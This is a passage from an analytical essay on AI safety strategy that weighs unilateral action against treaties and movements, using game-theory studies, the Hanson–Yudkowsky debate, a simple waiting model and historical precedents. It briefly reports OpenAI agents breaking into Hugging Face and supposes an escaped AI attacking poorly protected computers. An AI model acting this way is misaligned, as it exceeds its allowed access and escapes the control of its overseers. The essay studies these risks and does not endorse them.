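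The enemy might not have to be human. In *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, Barclay and Benard (2020) had 120 people play 20 rounds in groups of three as the owners of a firm that might go bankrupt. Each dollar a player contributed lowered the risk by half a percentage point. Half the groups read that rival businesses might drive the firm under, and the other half read that it might run out of money in an uncertain economy. The incentives were the same and less than 6% of the wording differed, but players who read about rivals contributed about 7 percentage points more of their money. Players also contributed 2.4 points more for every 10-point rise in the risk they perceived, so mentioning rivals had about the same effect as a 30-point rise in perceived risk.

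The difference seemed to shrink as the risk rose, and at the highest levels players contributed about equally for either reason. People who already think AI will probably kill them may not need an enemy to motivate them, but having one could help to recruit people who see the danger as remote.

Barclay and Benard also let players pay to change the level of risk that the others saw. On average, players exaggerated the risk, and those with a larger allowance did so in all 20 rounds. They typically spent $1.50 in the game's currency, which drew about $1.80 in extra contributions from the other two. *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that people exaggerate threats to keep their rank. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed warnings about AI as propaganda, and a movement whose leaders exaggerated would give him evidence for that claim.

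A shared target may motivate a group as well as an opponent does. In a 2017 study, Jordan, Jordan and Rand gave some groups a bonus for beating another group and others a bonus for reaching a fixed total, and contributions rose about equally. Majolo and Romero (2018), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, object that targets and opponents are inseparable in nature, because a competitor always sets a level to beat. That is a reasonable point about how humans evolved, but organisers can still set a target without an opponent, as Tegmark did when he invited lab employees to promise to sign if enough colleagues signed too.

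### AI as the common enemy of rival states

On a walk at their 1985 Geneva summit, Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States. Gorbachev was puzzled but said it would, according to SPSP, a society of social psychologists. Some people hope that dangerous AI could unite Washington and Beijing in the same way.

Some theory supports this hope. In De Jaegher and Hoyer's *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, players defend themselves against either a natural threat or an enemy. Protection against nature depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. When the threat is an enemy, protection depends on the player who contributes least (the weakest-link rule), so the players face an assurance game, in which joint defence is possible. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *Collective action and the common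 enemy effect*, add that an intelligent attacker makes a difference only if it can see the players' defences before it attacks and can't commit to attacking at random.

An AI that escaped its developers might well meet these conditions, because it could start with the worst-protected computers it could find. Each country would then have a selfish reason to help the other secure its data centres. Their planned channel for warning each other about AI accidents would be a small step toward such cooperation.

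Unlike Reagan's aliens, AI is being developed by the countries that would have to unite against it, and the United States and China can each imagine using it against the other. An American official who fears losing control of AI sees a threat to everybody, while one who fears a Chinese superintelligence sees a threat to his own country. The change of view that made Weisel and Zultan's players contribute less could also turn a reason to cooperate into a reason to race, though governments may not behave like students in a laboratory.

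### Hanson's "Total Tech Wars"

In his November 2008 post "Total Tech Wars", the economist Robin Hanson argued that people can cause a race by expecting one. The post appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). If one side believes the other will accept only total victory, it will refuse to cooperate and will tolerate little dissent at home. Hanson called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. The war can begin without fighting, since a side may prefer to build up its strength and strike at the end.

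Every new technology helps some people more than others, so people can see any new technology as a war. Hanson's main example was brain emulation, or running a copy of a human brain on a computer, which could make one firm enormously rich. But most firms that win a market don't use their profits to harm the losers, and he wanted firms with this technology to compete just as peacefully. He thought governments had wasted money on many races because they overestimated the advantage of being first and the harm of being second. He also asked people not to treat talk of total war as strong evidence that the speakers intended to fight one.

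Yudkowsky replied that he had never used such a warlike phrase, and that whether one group can take everything depends on the technology rather than on anyone's attitude. He described three possibilities:

1. Progress is smooth enough that nobody can dominate, even if nobody shares discoveries.
2. Progress is steeper, so a group that keeps its discoveries to itself can pull ahead and dominate, but not if everyone shares.
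3. Progress has cliffs. Even if everyone has shared until now, whoever makes the next discovery can take over.

Yudkowsky accepted that expectations could cause a contest only in the second case. If a secretive firm improves its technology by 50% a year and everyone else improves theirs by 20%, it is about nine times ahead after ten years. Firms that expect secrecy from others therefore have good reason to be secretive themselves. He thought AI belonged in the third case, where polite language would not remove the cliff.

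The next day, Yudkowsky added in "Singletons Rule OK" that a group able to take control need not hurt anyone. A singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single highest decision-maker, could be a benevolent AI or a democratic world government. Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton abhorrent, because rival powers would waste the universe's resources on defence and nobody could stop a sadist from torturing minds inside his own computers. He wanted Hanson to say what he would do, other than fight, if one project really could leap ahead.

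Hanson said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted its assumptions, but that a plan for one's AI to take over the world still sounded like a declaration of total war. Yudkowsky answered that he cooperated with the world whenever he went to the supermarket and that his project had not stabbed anyone. Hanson compared the project to a human about to step on an ant. The human may not be trying very hard, but an ant that understood would see it as total war. If the human announced his intention and had underestimated the ant, he could suffer badly.

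Hanson's warning applies even if he was wrong about the technology. A project that announces a plan to take over the world makes enemies needlessly if no project can do it, and gives everyone else a reason to stop it if one can. AI has so far looked most like Yudkowsky's second case, in which several labs are close in capability and each keeps some of its methods secret. This is the case in which talk of a winner-take-all race does the most harm. People who want a treaty can do this harm too, because they have to describe the race to explain why it should stop. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay in favour of cooperation, suggests not publicising the arms-race argument too openly in case it speeds up the race.

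### Ngo on seeking power for good reasons

*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) extended the worry from labs to the whole AI safety community. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, keep research secret and try to shape AI's values. Every effective group does some of this, but he thought safety advocates did more because they feel great urgency and focus on elites.

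Outsiders can't easily check motives, and selfish people also give noble reasons, so outsiders have good reason to judge a group by how much power it would gain. Ngo attributed several kinds of backlash to this, including hostile journalism, criticism of billionaire donors and a movement to speed up AI by releasing models openly. He expected the backlash to get worse as more people realised how valuable control of AI would be, because people very good at winning power struggles would join in.

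His argument counts against some consensus-builders as well as people who act alone. A lobbyist who arranges a treaty in private meetings may look no more trustworthy than a lab that wants to build superintelligence first. Safety advocates also helped found three leading labs. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, remarked that people would suspect something had gone wrong if climate campaigners had founded the three biggest oil companies.

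Ngo's remedy was to inform the public, support measures that keep anyone from gaining too much power, and care more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already fear AI. He also warned against feeling responsible for making everything go well, because people who feel this way try to control others, provoke resistance, become more worried and then seek still more control.

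A later reviewer of Ngo's post thought Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to keep a prominent issue from dividing Americans by party, even when its advocates behave cooperatively. This is a fair criticism, but the advocates' behaviour can still matter, because the same public attention could produce a much worse reaction if they were also trying to gain control of the technology.

### Naming enemies inside the field

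Safety advocates also disagree about how to treat one another. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark divided them into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first and safely, while Camp B doesn't want anyone to race. Members of both camps had signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. Tegmark found that politicians saw only people for AI and people against it, so he wanted the 2025 statement to make the difference between the camps visible.

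One reader agreed the difference was real but worried naming the camps would harden them, and thought the post's title encouraged polarisation. Another defended the division because the old alliance had joined people who want to prevent superintelligence with people who want to build it. He said he disliked polarisation, but not as much as the prospect of everyone he loved being killed. A third proposed a group for people who were unsure and wanted to support both alignment research and efforts to stop the race, but another reader called that group "fake".

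Quarrels between factions of the same movement may be hard to avoid. *Fear of Being Supplanted*, a 2025 study of social movements, asked people about a faction that might replace their own as the movement's true representative. They were more willing to cooperate with that faction than with ideological opponents, but felt more in competition with it over who represented the movement.

Tegmark's division was useful for showing politicians that a safety-minded lab might still oppose a halt, but less useful for telling friends from enemies. Amodei didn't sign the 2025 statement, but within a year he was calling for a slower pace. Tegmark could reply that public pressure helped persuade him, and it may have. The two sides still disagreed sharply in November 2026, when Tegmark and others signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

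In early 2026 people in the field argued about whether to call anyone an enemy. Yudkowsky had publicly warned political leaders that AI executives would discard them once they were no longer useful. Some safety advocates objected that telling two groups they are enemies makes them more likely to become enemies, even if the speaker is sincere. They distinguished enmity from conflict, in which people may still look for a solution that suits both sides. By their standard, privately telling a colleague that two leaders hate each other does a little harm, and announcing it on social media does much more.

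Critics replied that enmity is often one-sided, and that people who don't recognise an enemy are easy to exploit. One said that no compromise was possible with people who insist on building something that will probably destroy humanity. Others answered that it is better to condemn what a researcher is doing than to call him a murderer. If he is called a murderer, he may decide that he has nothing more to lose, and people who might have persuaded him may stop trying. This seems right for researchers, who can resign or press their employers to slow down. It is less convincing as a reason to hide a real conflict of interest from politicians, who have to decide whom to regulate.

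### The dispute over a mass movement

The largest argument about tactics is whether to build a popular movement. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), expects one to do more harm than good. Few people will march about loss of control, so organisers will have to draw on anger about jobs, inequality and the environment, and those causes may take over. A movement also needs a fixed demand, while the policies that would help change with the technology. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union, for example, united people with very different motives around one demand, but its supporters didn't follow its leaders to other issues. Nor could AI safety campaigners adjust their demands by counting deaths, as road safety campaigners can, because nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling.

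Leicht also thinks organisers could spoil existing public support. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. He believes they did so partly because opposition to the ban looked genuine, and that they might have dismissed it if safety donors had paid to organise it. He prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

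His point about changing policies is strong against a movement for detailed regulation but much weaker against one for a halt, because the demand to stop would stay the same even as better algorithms changed the details. His worry about other causes taking over is harder to answer. A campaign against data centres could succeed by getting them moved to another state, which would satisfy the neighbours without addressing superintelligence.

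Supporters of a movement reply that the quiet approach has already failed. President Trump cancelled the 2023 order on AI that safety advocates had helped to shape, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI Act. A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found that extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group, so campaigners may need allies to get the issue before Congress at all. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, wants campaigners to approach parents worried about chatbots and towns worried about data centres. McCoy argues that Congress will pass some law on AI anyway and that the people who organise will shape it. At most a couple of hundred people joined a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, which suggests that the present message doesn't draw many people.

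### Violence and elections in 2026

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a list of other AI executives' names and addresses in his bag. Within two days they arrested two other people, apparently unconnected to him, over a shooting at the house, and released them while the investigation continued. The 20-year-old had reportedly written about extinction from AI and posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. PauseAI condemned the attack, but many other people celebrated it on social media.

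Transformer argues that a larger movement would give angry people something lawful to do, and points out that decades of climate activism have led to few attacks on oil executives. Leicht fears that the public will blame every safety organisation for the worst person in the movement. There is some evidence for both views. Insulate Britain protesters made themselves unpopular by blocking roads, but more moderate groups then made progress on home insulation. Research suggests that moderates benefit only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals, and Leicht doubts that people could do so when safety groups share donors. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words.

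Leading the Future claimed to have raised $140 million by the spring. After the November midterm elections, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety ones well, though AI did not seem to have decided many races. The safety side therefore survived its first large fight with a rich opponent, but the result doesn't show that voters want to stop superintelligence.

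AI safety is not yet a partisan cause. Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn led much of the opposition to the ban on state laws, and candidates of both parties campaigned on AI in 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Felix de Simone of PauseAI's American branch wants AI safety to stay nonpartisan because he saw climate change become partisan in the United States as the climate movement grew. This will become harder in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress under a Republican president who calls fear of AI a hoax. The Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds vote, so any treaty will need support from both parties.

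## How long each route takes and how often it succeeds

Suppose the lab head can act alone today, with probability p of making the world safe. Alternatively, she can work for an agreement that would succeed with probability q but take T years to arrange. Catastrophe strikes at a rate of h a year in the meantime, so the chance of reaching the agreement without one is e^(−hT). Waiting is better if

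q × e^(−hT) > p

or, solving for the wait, if T is less than ln(q / p) / h. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI.

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, it pays to wait up to 11 years if h is 0.1, which means a chance of catastrophe of about 10% a year. If h is 0.3, or about 26% a year, it pays to wait only 3.7 years. Other values give these limits, in years:

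| Chance of success | h = 0.02 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone 0.2, agreement 0.3 | 20 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Alone 0.1, agreement 0.3 | 55 | 11 | 3.7 |
| Alone 0.1, agreement 0.9 | 110 | 22 | 7.3 |
| Alone 0.01, agreement 0.3 | 170 | 34 | 11 |

Tripling q from 0.3 to 0.9 only doubles the wait she should accept, while tripling h cuts it by two thirds. Two people with the same opinion of politicians can still disagree about waiting if one expects AI to become dangerous much sooner. Wentworth thought aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, so he would put q below p, which makes no wait worthwhile.

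### Following both routes at once

The lab head can often try something alone and keep negotiating. Suppose her attempt fails without causing a catastrophe, and the agreement then has a chance of q′ instead of q. Her overall chance is

p + (1 − p) × q′ × e^(−hT)

With p = 0.1, q = 0.3, h = 0.1 and a wait of five years, seeking only the agreement gives her an 18% chance of success. Trying alone first raises this to 26% if failure doesn't affect the chance of agreement, but lowers it to 10% if failure rules agreement out. The two options are equally good when q′, the chance of agreement after a failed attempt, is 0.15, so trying alone first is worthwhile unless failure would more than halve the chance of agreement.

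A public warning that people ignore probably leaves the chance of building consensus about where it was. A failed attempt at sabotage could bring that chance close to zero, and Critch feared that merely planning a pivotal act would reduce it years before anyone attempted the act. A failed attempt to build a safe superintelligence might kill everyone, which would end any chance of consensus.

A lone act can also be worthwhile if it has no chance of solving the problem by itself. Suppose h is 0.3 and the agreement is five years away:

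| What her act changes | Chance that the agreement succeeds in time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7% |
| q rises from 0.3 to 0.4 | 8.9% |
| The agreement comes a year sooner | 9.0% |
| h falls from 0.3 to 0.2 | 11.0% |

Slowing AI down helps most in this example, although one lab can rarely cut the whole world's danger by a third.

She also doesn't know how long the agreement will take. If five years is only the average, and the agreement has the same chance of coming each month until it does, e^(−hT) becomes 1 / (1 + hT) and her chance rises from 6.7% to 12%. It rises because an early agreement, by avoiding years of danger, would help her chance more than a very long delay would hurt it.

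### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In 1935 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that scientists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results in nuclear physics only with one another. He predicted that people would think it too early to act until it was too late. Britain's leading physicists correctly thought the chain reaction he had in mind was unworkable, and they found secrecy alien to science, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

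News that uranium atoms could split reached New York in January 1939. Szilard realised that each atom that split might release neutrons that would split others, and that this could lead to a bomb. When he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might send a cable proposing secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot-Curie's team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

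Fermi had by then agreed to delay the Columbia group's own papers, because Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. On 31 March Szilard's friends finally cabled Paris. They suggested that scientists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr and a rival group in Washington also went along with the plan, although Bohr doubted that it would work.

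Joliot-Curie refused in the first week of April. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he needed to publish first to get money for research on nuclear power. He had also seen an American press report that wrongly credited the Washington group with his discovery. Above all, his team could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have seemed more plausible.

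On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. It was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research.

The attempt lasted nine weeks. It failed because of a single holdout, as Yudkowsky expected of strategies that require unanimity, but the holdout was as worried about Hitler as everyone else. He was in something like an assurance game and didn't trust the others to hold back.

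Szilard and his colleagues then had more success by keeping their own work secret. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his paper on how to build a reactor. That spring Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but he agreed when a senior colleague at Columbia asked. German scientists later got the wrong figure for carbon, gave up on it, and spent the war trying to get enough heavy hydrogen instead. One laboratory's silence may therefore have mattered more than the failed pact, though nobody can know what the Germans would have done with the right figure.

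In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, who hadn't seen the connection with fission, published a result that was an important step towards making plutonium. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors proposing that they send him sensitive papers before printing them. Within a few weeks he had stopped American publication of important results on fission. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls the arrangement "purely voluntary" and very successful.

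Breit succeeded about 16 months after Szilard's letter to Paris. But he needed the cooperation of only American editors and physicists, and the secrecy protected an American bomb rather than preventing one. An agreement to stop superintelligence would have to include rivals like those Breit wanted to hide the research from.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned work that might have put genes from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that it could endanger laboratory staff. Berg could not be certain it was safe, so he postponed the work without waiting for other laboratories to do the same.

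By the summer of 1973, others had spliced genes into bacteria, and several scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to address the danger. Berg met a small group in April 1974. On 26 July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend two types of experiment: giving bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance, and joining genes from animal viruses to the small rings of DNA that bacteria exchange (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Many scientists protested, but all complied.

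About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They voted, though not unanimously, to resume recombinant DNA research under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued its guidelines in July 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment, stricter for more dangerous experiments. Politicians proposed laws but passed none. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* attributes the guidelines' success partly to scientists' sense of duty and partly to money, since the institutes funded most of the research and could withdraw support.

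The moratorium shows that a profession can agree within a year to stop, before anyone has been hurt. But the agreement may not have prevented a disaster. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. He also doubts that a similar conference would work on issues that involve economic interests and entrenched opponents, as AI does. AI companies expect enormous profits, and no funder of AI research has the institutes' influence. However, far fewer labs could train the most dangerous models than could splice genes in 1974.

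### Treaties between governments

Ireland proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in October 1958, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously called for negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union took until August 1967 to present identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in March 1970. By then France and China had tested their first bombs, and the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* says Israel had secretly become able to build one.

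The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states to ratify it before it took effect. France and China didn't join until 1992. It now has 191 parties, according to To Vima. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own weapons.

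While diplomats were finishing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a US State Department analyst noticed that a country could legally come close to having a bomb, withdraw, and then build one quickly (National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*). North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. MIRI's draft agreement on AI has a similar weakness, because a country that left would keep its chips.

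The treaty has been harder to improve than to keep. The five-yearly review conferences work by consensus, and the last three, in 2015, 2022 and May 2026, ended without agreement. Goodman (2026) says in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each deadlocked over a single regional issue, most recently Iran. In 2026 negotiators could not adopt the text even after removing a call for the United States and Russia to replace New START, which had expired in February, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

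The Montreal Protocol took longer still. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 without waiting for other countries. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*.

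The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 countries to take effect, as long as they together accounted for two thirds of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Members then restricted trade with everyone else, which gave holdouts a reason to join. An AI treaty could copy this design if the countries with most of the chips joined first. But manufacturers could replace CFCs fairly cheaply. The ozone layer also thinned gradually and could recover, so governments could start 15 years after the first warning and still succeed. Starting late with superintelligence might be useless.

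Talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, have moved even more slowly. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to write them, and nobody has decided whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work by October 2027, more than a year before the experts' deadline (DefenseScoop, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines*, 2026).

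### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whether or not anyone else did. His officials had reviewed the policy for about six months, and he needed no other country's consent. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Other governments found it easier to negotiate once a superpower had given up the weapons, and in 1972 they completed a treaty banning them, which took effect in 1975.

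This is probably the best example of a lone act that made agreement more likely. The United States gave up little, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But the most dangerous rival, the Soviet Union, signed the treaty while secretly expanding its own programme, and the treaty had no inspections. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and admitted the truth only in 1992.

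The waiting model shows how these delays would affect a world in which catastrophe could come in any year:

| From first move to result | Years | No catastrophe by then if h = 0.1 | No catastrophe by then if h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1973–74 | 1 | 90% | 74% |
| American secrecy about fission, 1939–40 | 1.4 | 87% | 66% |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1973–76 | 3 | 74% | 41% |
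| Nixon's announcement to a treaty in force, 1969–75 | 5.3 | 59% | 20% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1958–70 | 11.4 | 32% | 3% |
| Autonomous weapons talks, 2013–26, no rules yet | 13 | 27% | 2% |
| Montreal Protocol, 1974–89 | 14.5 | 23% | 1% |

If p is 0.1 and q is 0.3, waiting is better only when the chance of reaching the end of the wait is above one third. At h = 0.3, only the agreements among scientists were quick enough. At h = 0.1, the ban on biological weapons was also quick enough, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty was slightly too slow.

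### How often movements and treaties succeed

All these cases are well known, which makes them a biased sample. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that history books mostly leave out movements that had no effect. They also mostly leave out treaties that nobody negotiated, and few people hear about lone acts such as keeping a discovery quiet. A better estimate of q would include the failures and separate the chance of reaching an agreement from the chance that the agreement works.

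The best-known figures on movements come from *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020). They cover mass campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence and had ended by 2019. About 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded and another 16% had limited success, while 26% of the violent ones succeeded. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns have succeeded. Their average peak participation also fell, from 2.7% of a country's population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010.

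An AI treaty might be easier to win because it doesn't require overthrowing a government. But a campaign in one country cannot bind another. This count also includes campaigns only after they have become large, so it would have excluded the couple of hundred people who marched to Anthropic's office in March 2026.

In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, McAdam looked for the failures that studies of existing movements miss. He and Hilary Boudet studied 20 American communities where companies wanted to build energy projects that the government considered environmentally risky. Only one produced an opposition movement, and it was small and brief. That community accounted for 24 of the 28 protests, and in almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project for its jobs. If one threat in 20 produced a movement and half of all movements won, campaigners would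 succeed about 2.5% of the time. The two studies are too different to take that figure literally, but it shows how misleading it would be to set q at one half.

McAdam thinks movements usually start inside existing groups, as the American civil rights movement did in Black churches, and that they depend on who asks people to join. When the ministers of Montgomery, Alabama, told their congregations to stay off the buses, the boycott was an immediate success. Szilard didn't have the standing with the French that the ministers had with their congregations, and a little-known campaigner may not have it with an AI lab's staff.

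Signed treaties have mostly failed to achieve what they were meant to, according to the first systematic review of treaties' effects, which Poirier and Hoffman summarise in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Only those on trade and finance consistently worked. The review drew on 224 studies. Earth.Org describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly the number of treaties in existence.

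Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve a treaty's results. This is somewhat encouraging for an AI treaty with inspections and sanctions, though reluctant governments usually try to remove such terms before signing. Treaties also tend to bring their benefits relatively late, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, a study of the tobacco treaty. A protocol against smuggling that tobacco negotiators adopted in 2012 took until 2018 to enter into force.

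Nobody has comparable figures for lone acts. Nixon and Szilard could each do something useful alone, but neither could have ended the danger that way. No one has ever tried to make a superintelligence safe, and the chance of success, p, depends almost entirely on how hard alignment turns out to be.

### AI's pace and Congress's

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei described politics as moving much more slowly than AI. Congress can take several years to act, but he expected "powerful AI" if AI kept improving with computing power as it had for another year or two. He describes powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre. He thought governments' early steps were already at least a year behind.

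He also defended some of the delay, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have burdened companies and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. California and New York passed such laws in 2025, and Illinois did in early 2026. In the model's terms, q rises as people learn more, and waiting adds little risk while AI is still weak. Two years of learning carry a 4% chance of catastrophe if h is 0.02 and a 45% chance if h is 0.3.

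Amodei's company sells the technology whose power he is predicting, but other forecasts are no more reassuring. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, might take only three to 12 months by default. The evidence that one has begun is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress and said that about 88% of code changes still needed a person's help (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

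By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) says each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

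If the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on its first day in January 2027 and President Trump signed it, most of it would take effect in July 2028, a month after Amodei's "year or two" ends. The 18-month delay would also reduce the agreement's chance of success by 14% at h = 0.1 and by 36% at h = 0.3. A new regulator needs time to hire staff and write tests, but Congress could shorten the delay by paying for this work before it agrees on the limits.

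Weaker measures have come much faster. Six companies signed the White House accord on outside evaluators 17 days after Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI paused its own training twice without waiting for anyone. Such steps may slightly lower h while slower institutions catch up, but companies and presidents can drop them just as quickly.

### Whether warnings shorten the wait

In the spring of 1940, the threat from Germany helped Szilard's cause more than a year of argument had. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the censorship plan. The war had the opposite effect on the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had noticed in 1939 that a chain reaction might be possible and vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom et al., set off Britain's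 bomb project. A frightening event can lead people to restrain themselves together if they fear the technology, or to race each other if they fear a rival will get it.

Accidents have a better record than wars of prompting international agreements. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and within five months governments adopted a convention requiring countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned most nuclear tests within ten months. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before anyone had confirmed the cause.

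In all these cases, people had already done much of the work. Diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before Chernobyl. The Cuban crisis didn't produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took seven more years.

The AI warnings of 2026 have followed much the same pattern. Amodei thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos made many policymakers more willing to act. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the leading labs called within two months for a slower pace, and the US and Chinese governments planned a channel for reporting accidents. Five months after the break-in, the US still has no binding federal limit on frontier AI. Warnings seem to bring forward steps that people have already prepared and that require little sacrifice. McAdam's 19 quiet communities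 suggest that many warnings have no effect unless somebody persuades people that the threat affects them.

An incident can also make people less willing to wait. If it halves the time an agreement will take but convinces the lab head that the yearly danger is twice as high, their product, hT, stays the same and so does her decision. If it frightens her without prompting any government to act, she has more reason to act alone.

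Todd and MIRI both want people to prepare a slowdown before an event such as an AI escaping creates the political will for one. Suppose preparation takes three years and a decisive warning comes three years from now. If q and h are both 0.3, starting to prepare only after the warning gives a 5% chance of a successful agreement. Starting today gives a 12% chance, slightly better than the 10% the lab head gets by acting alone.
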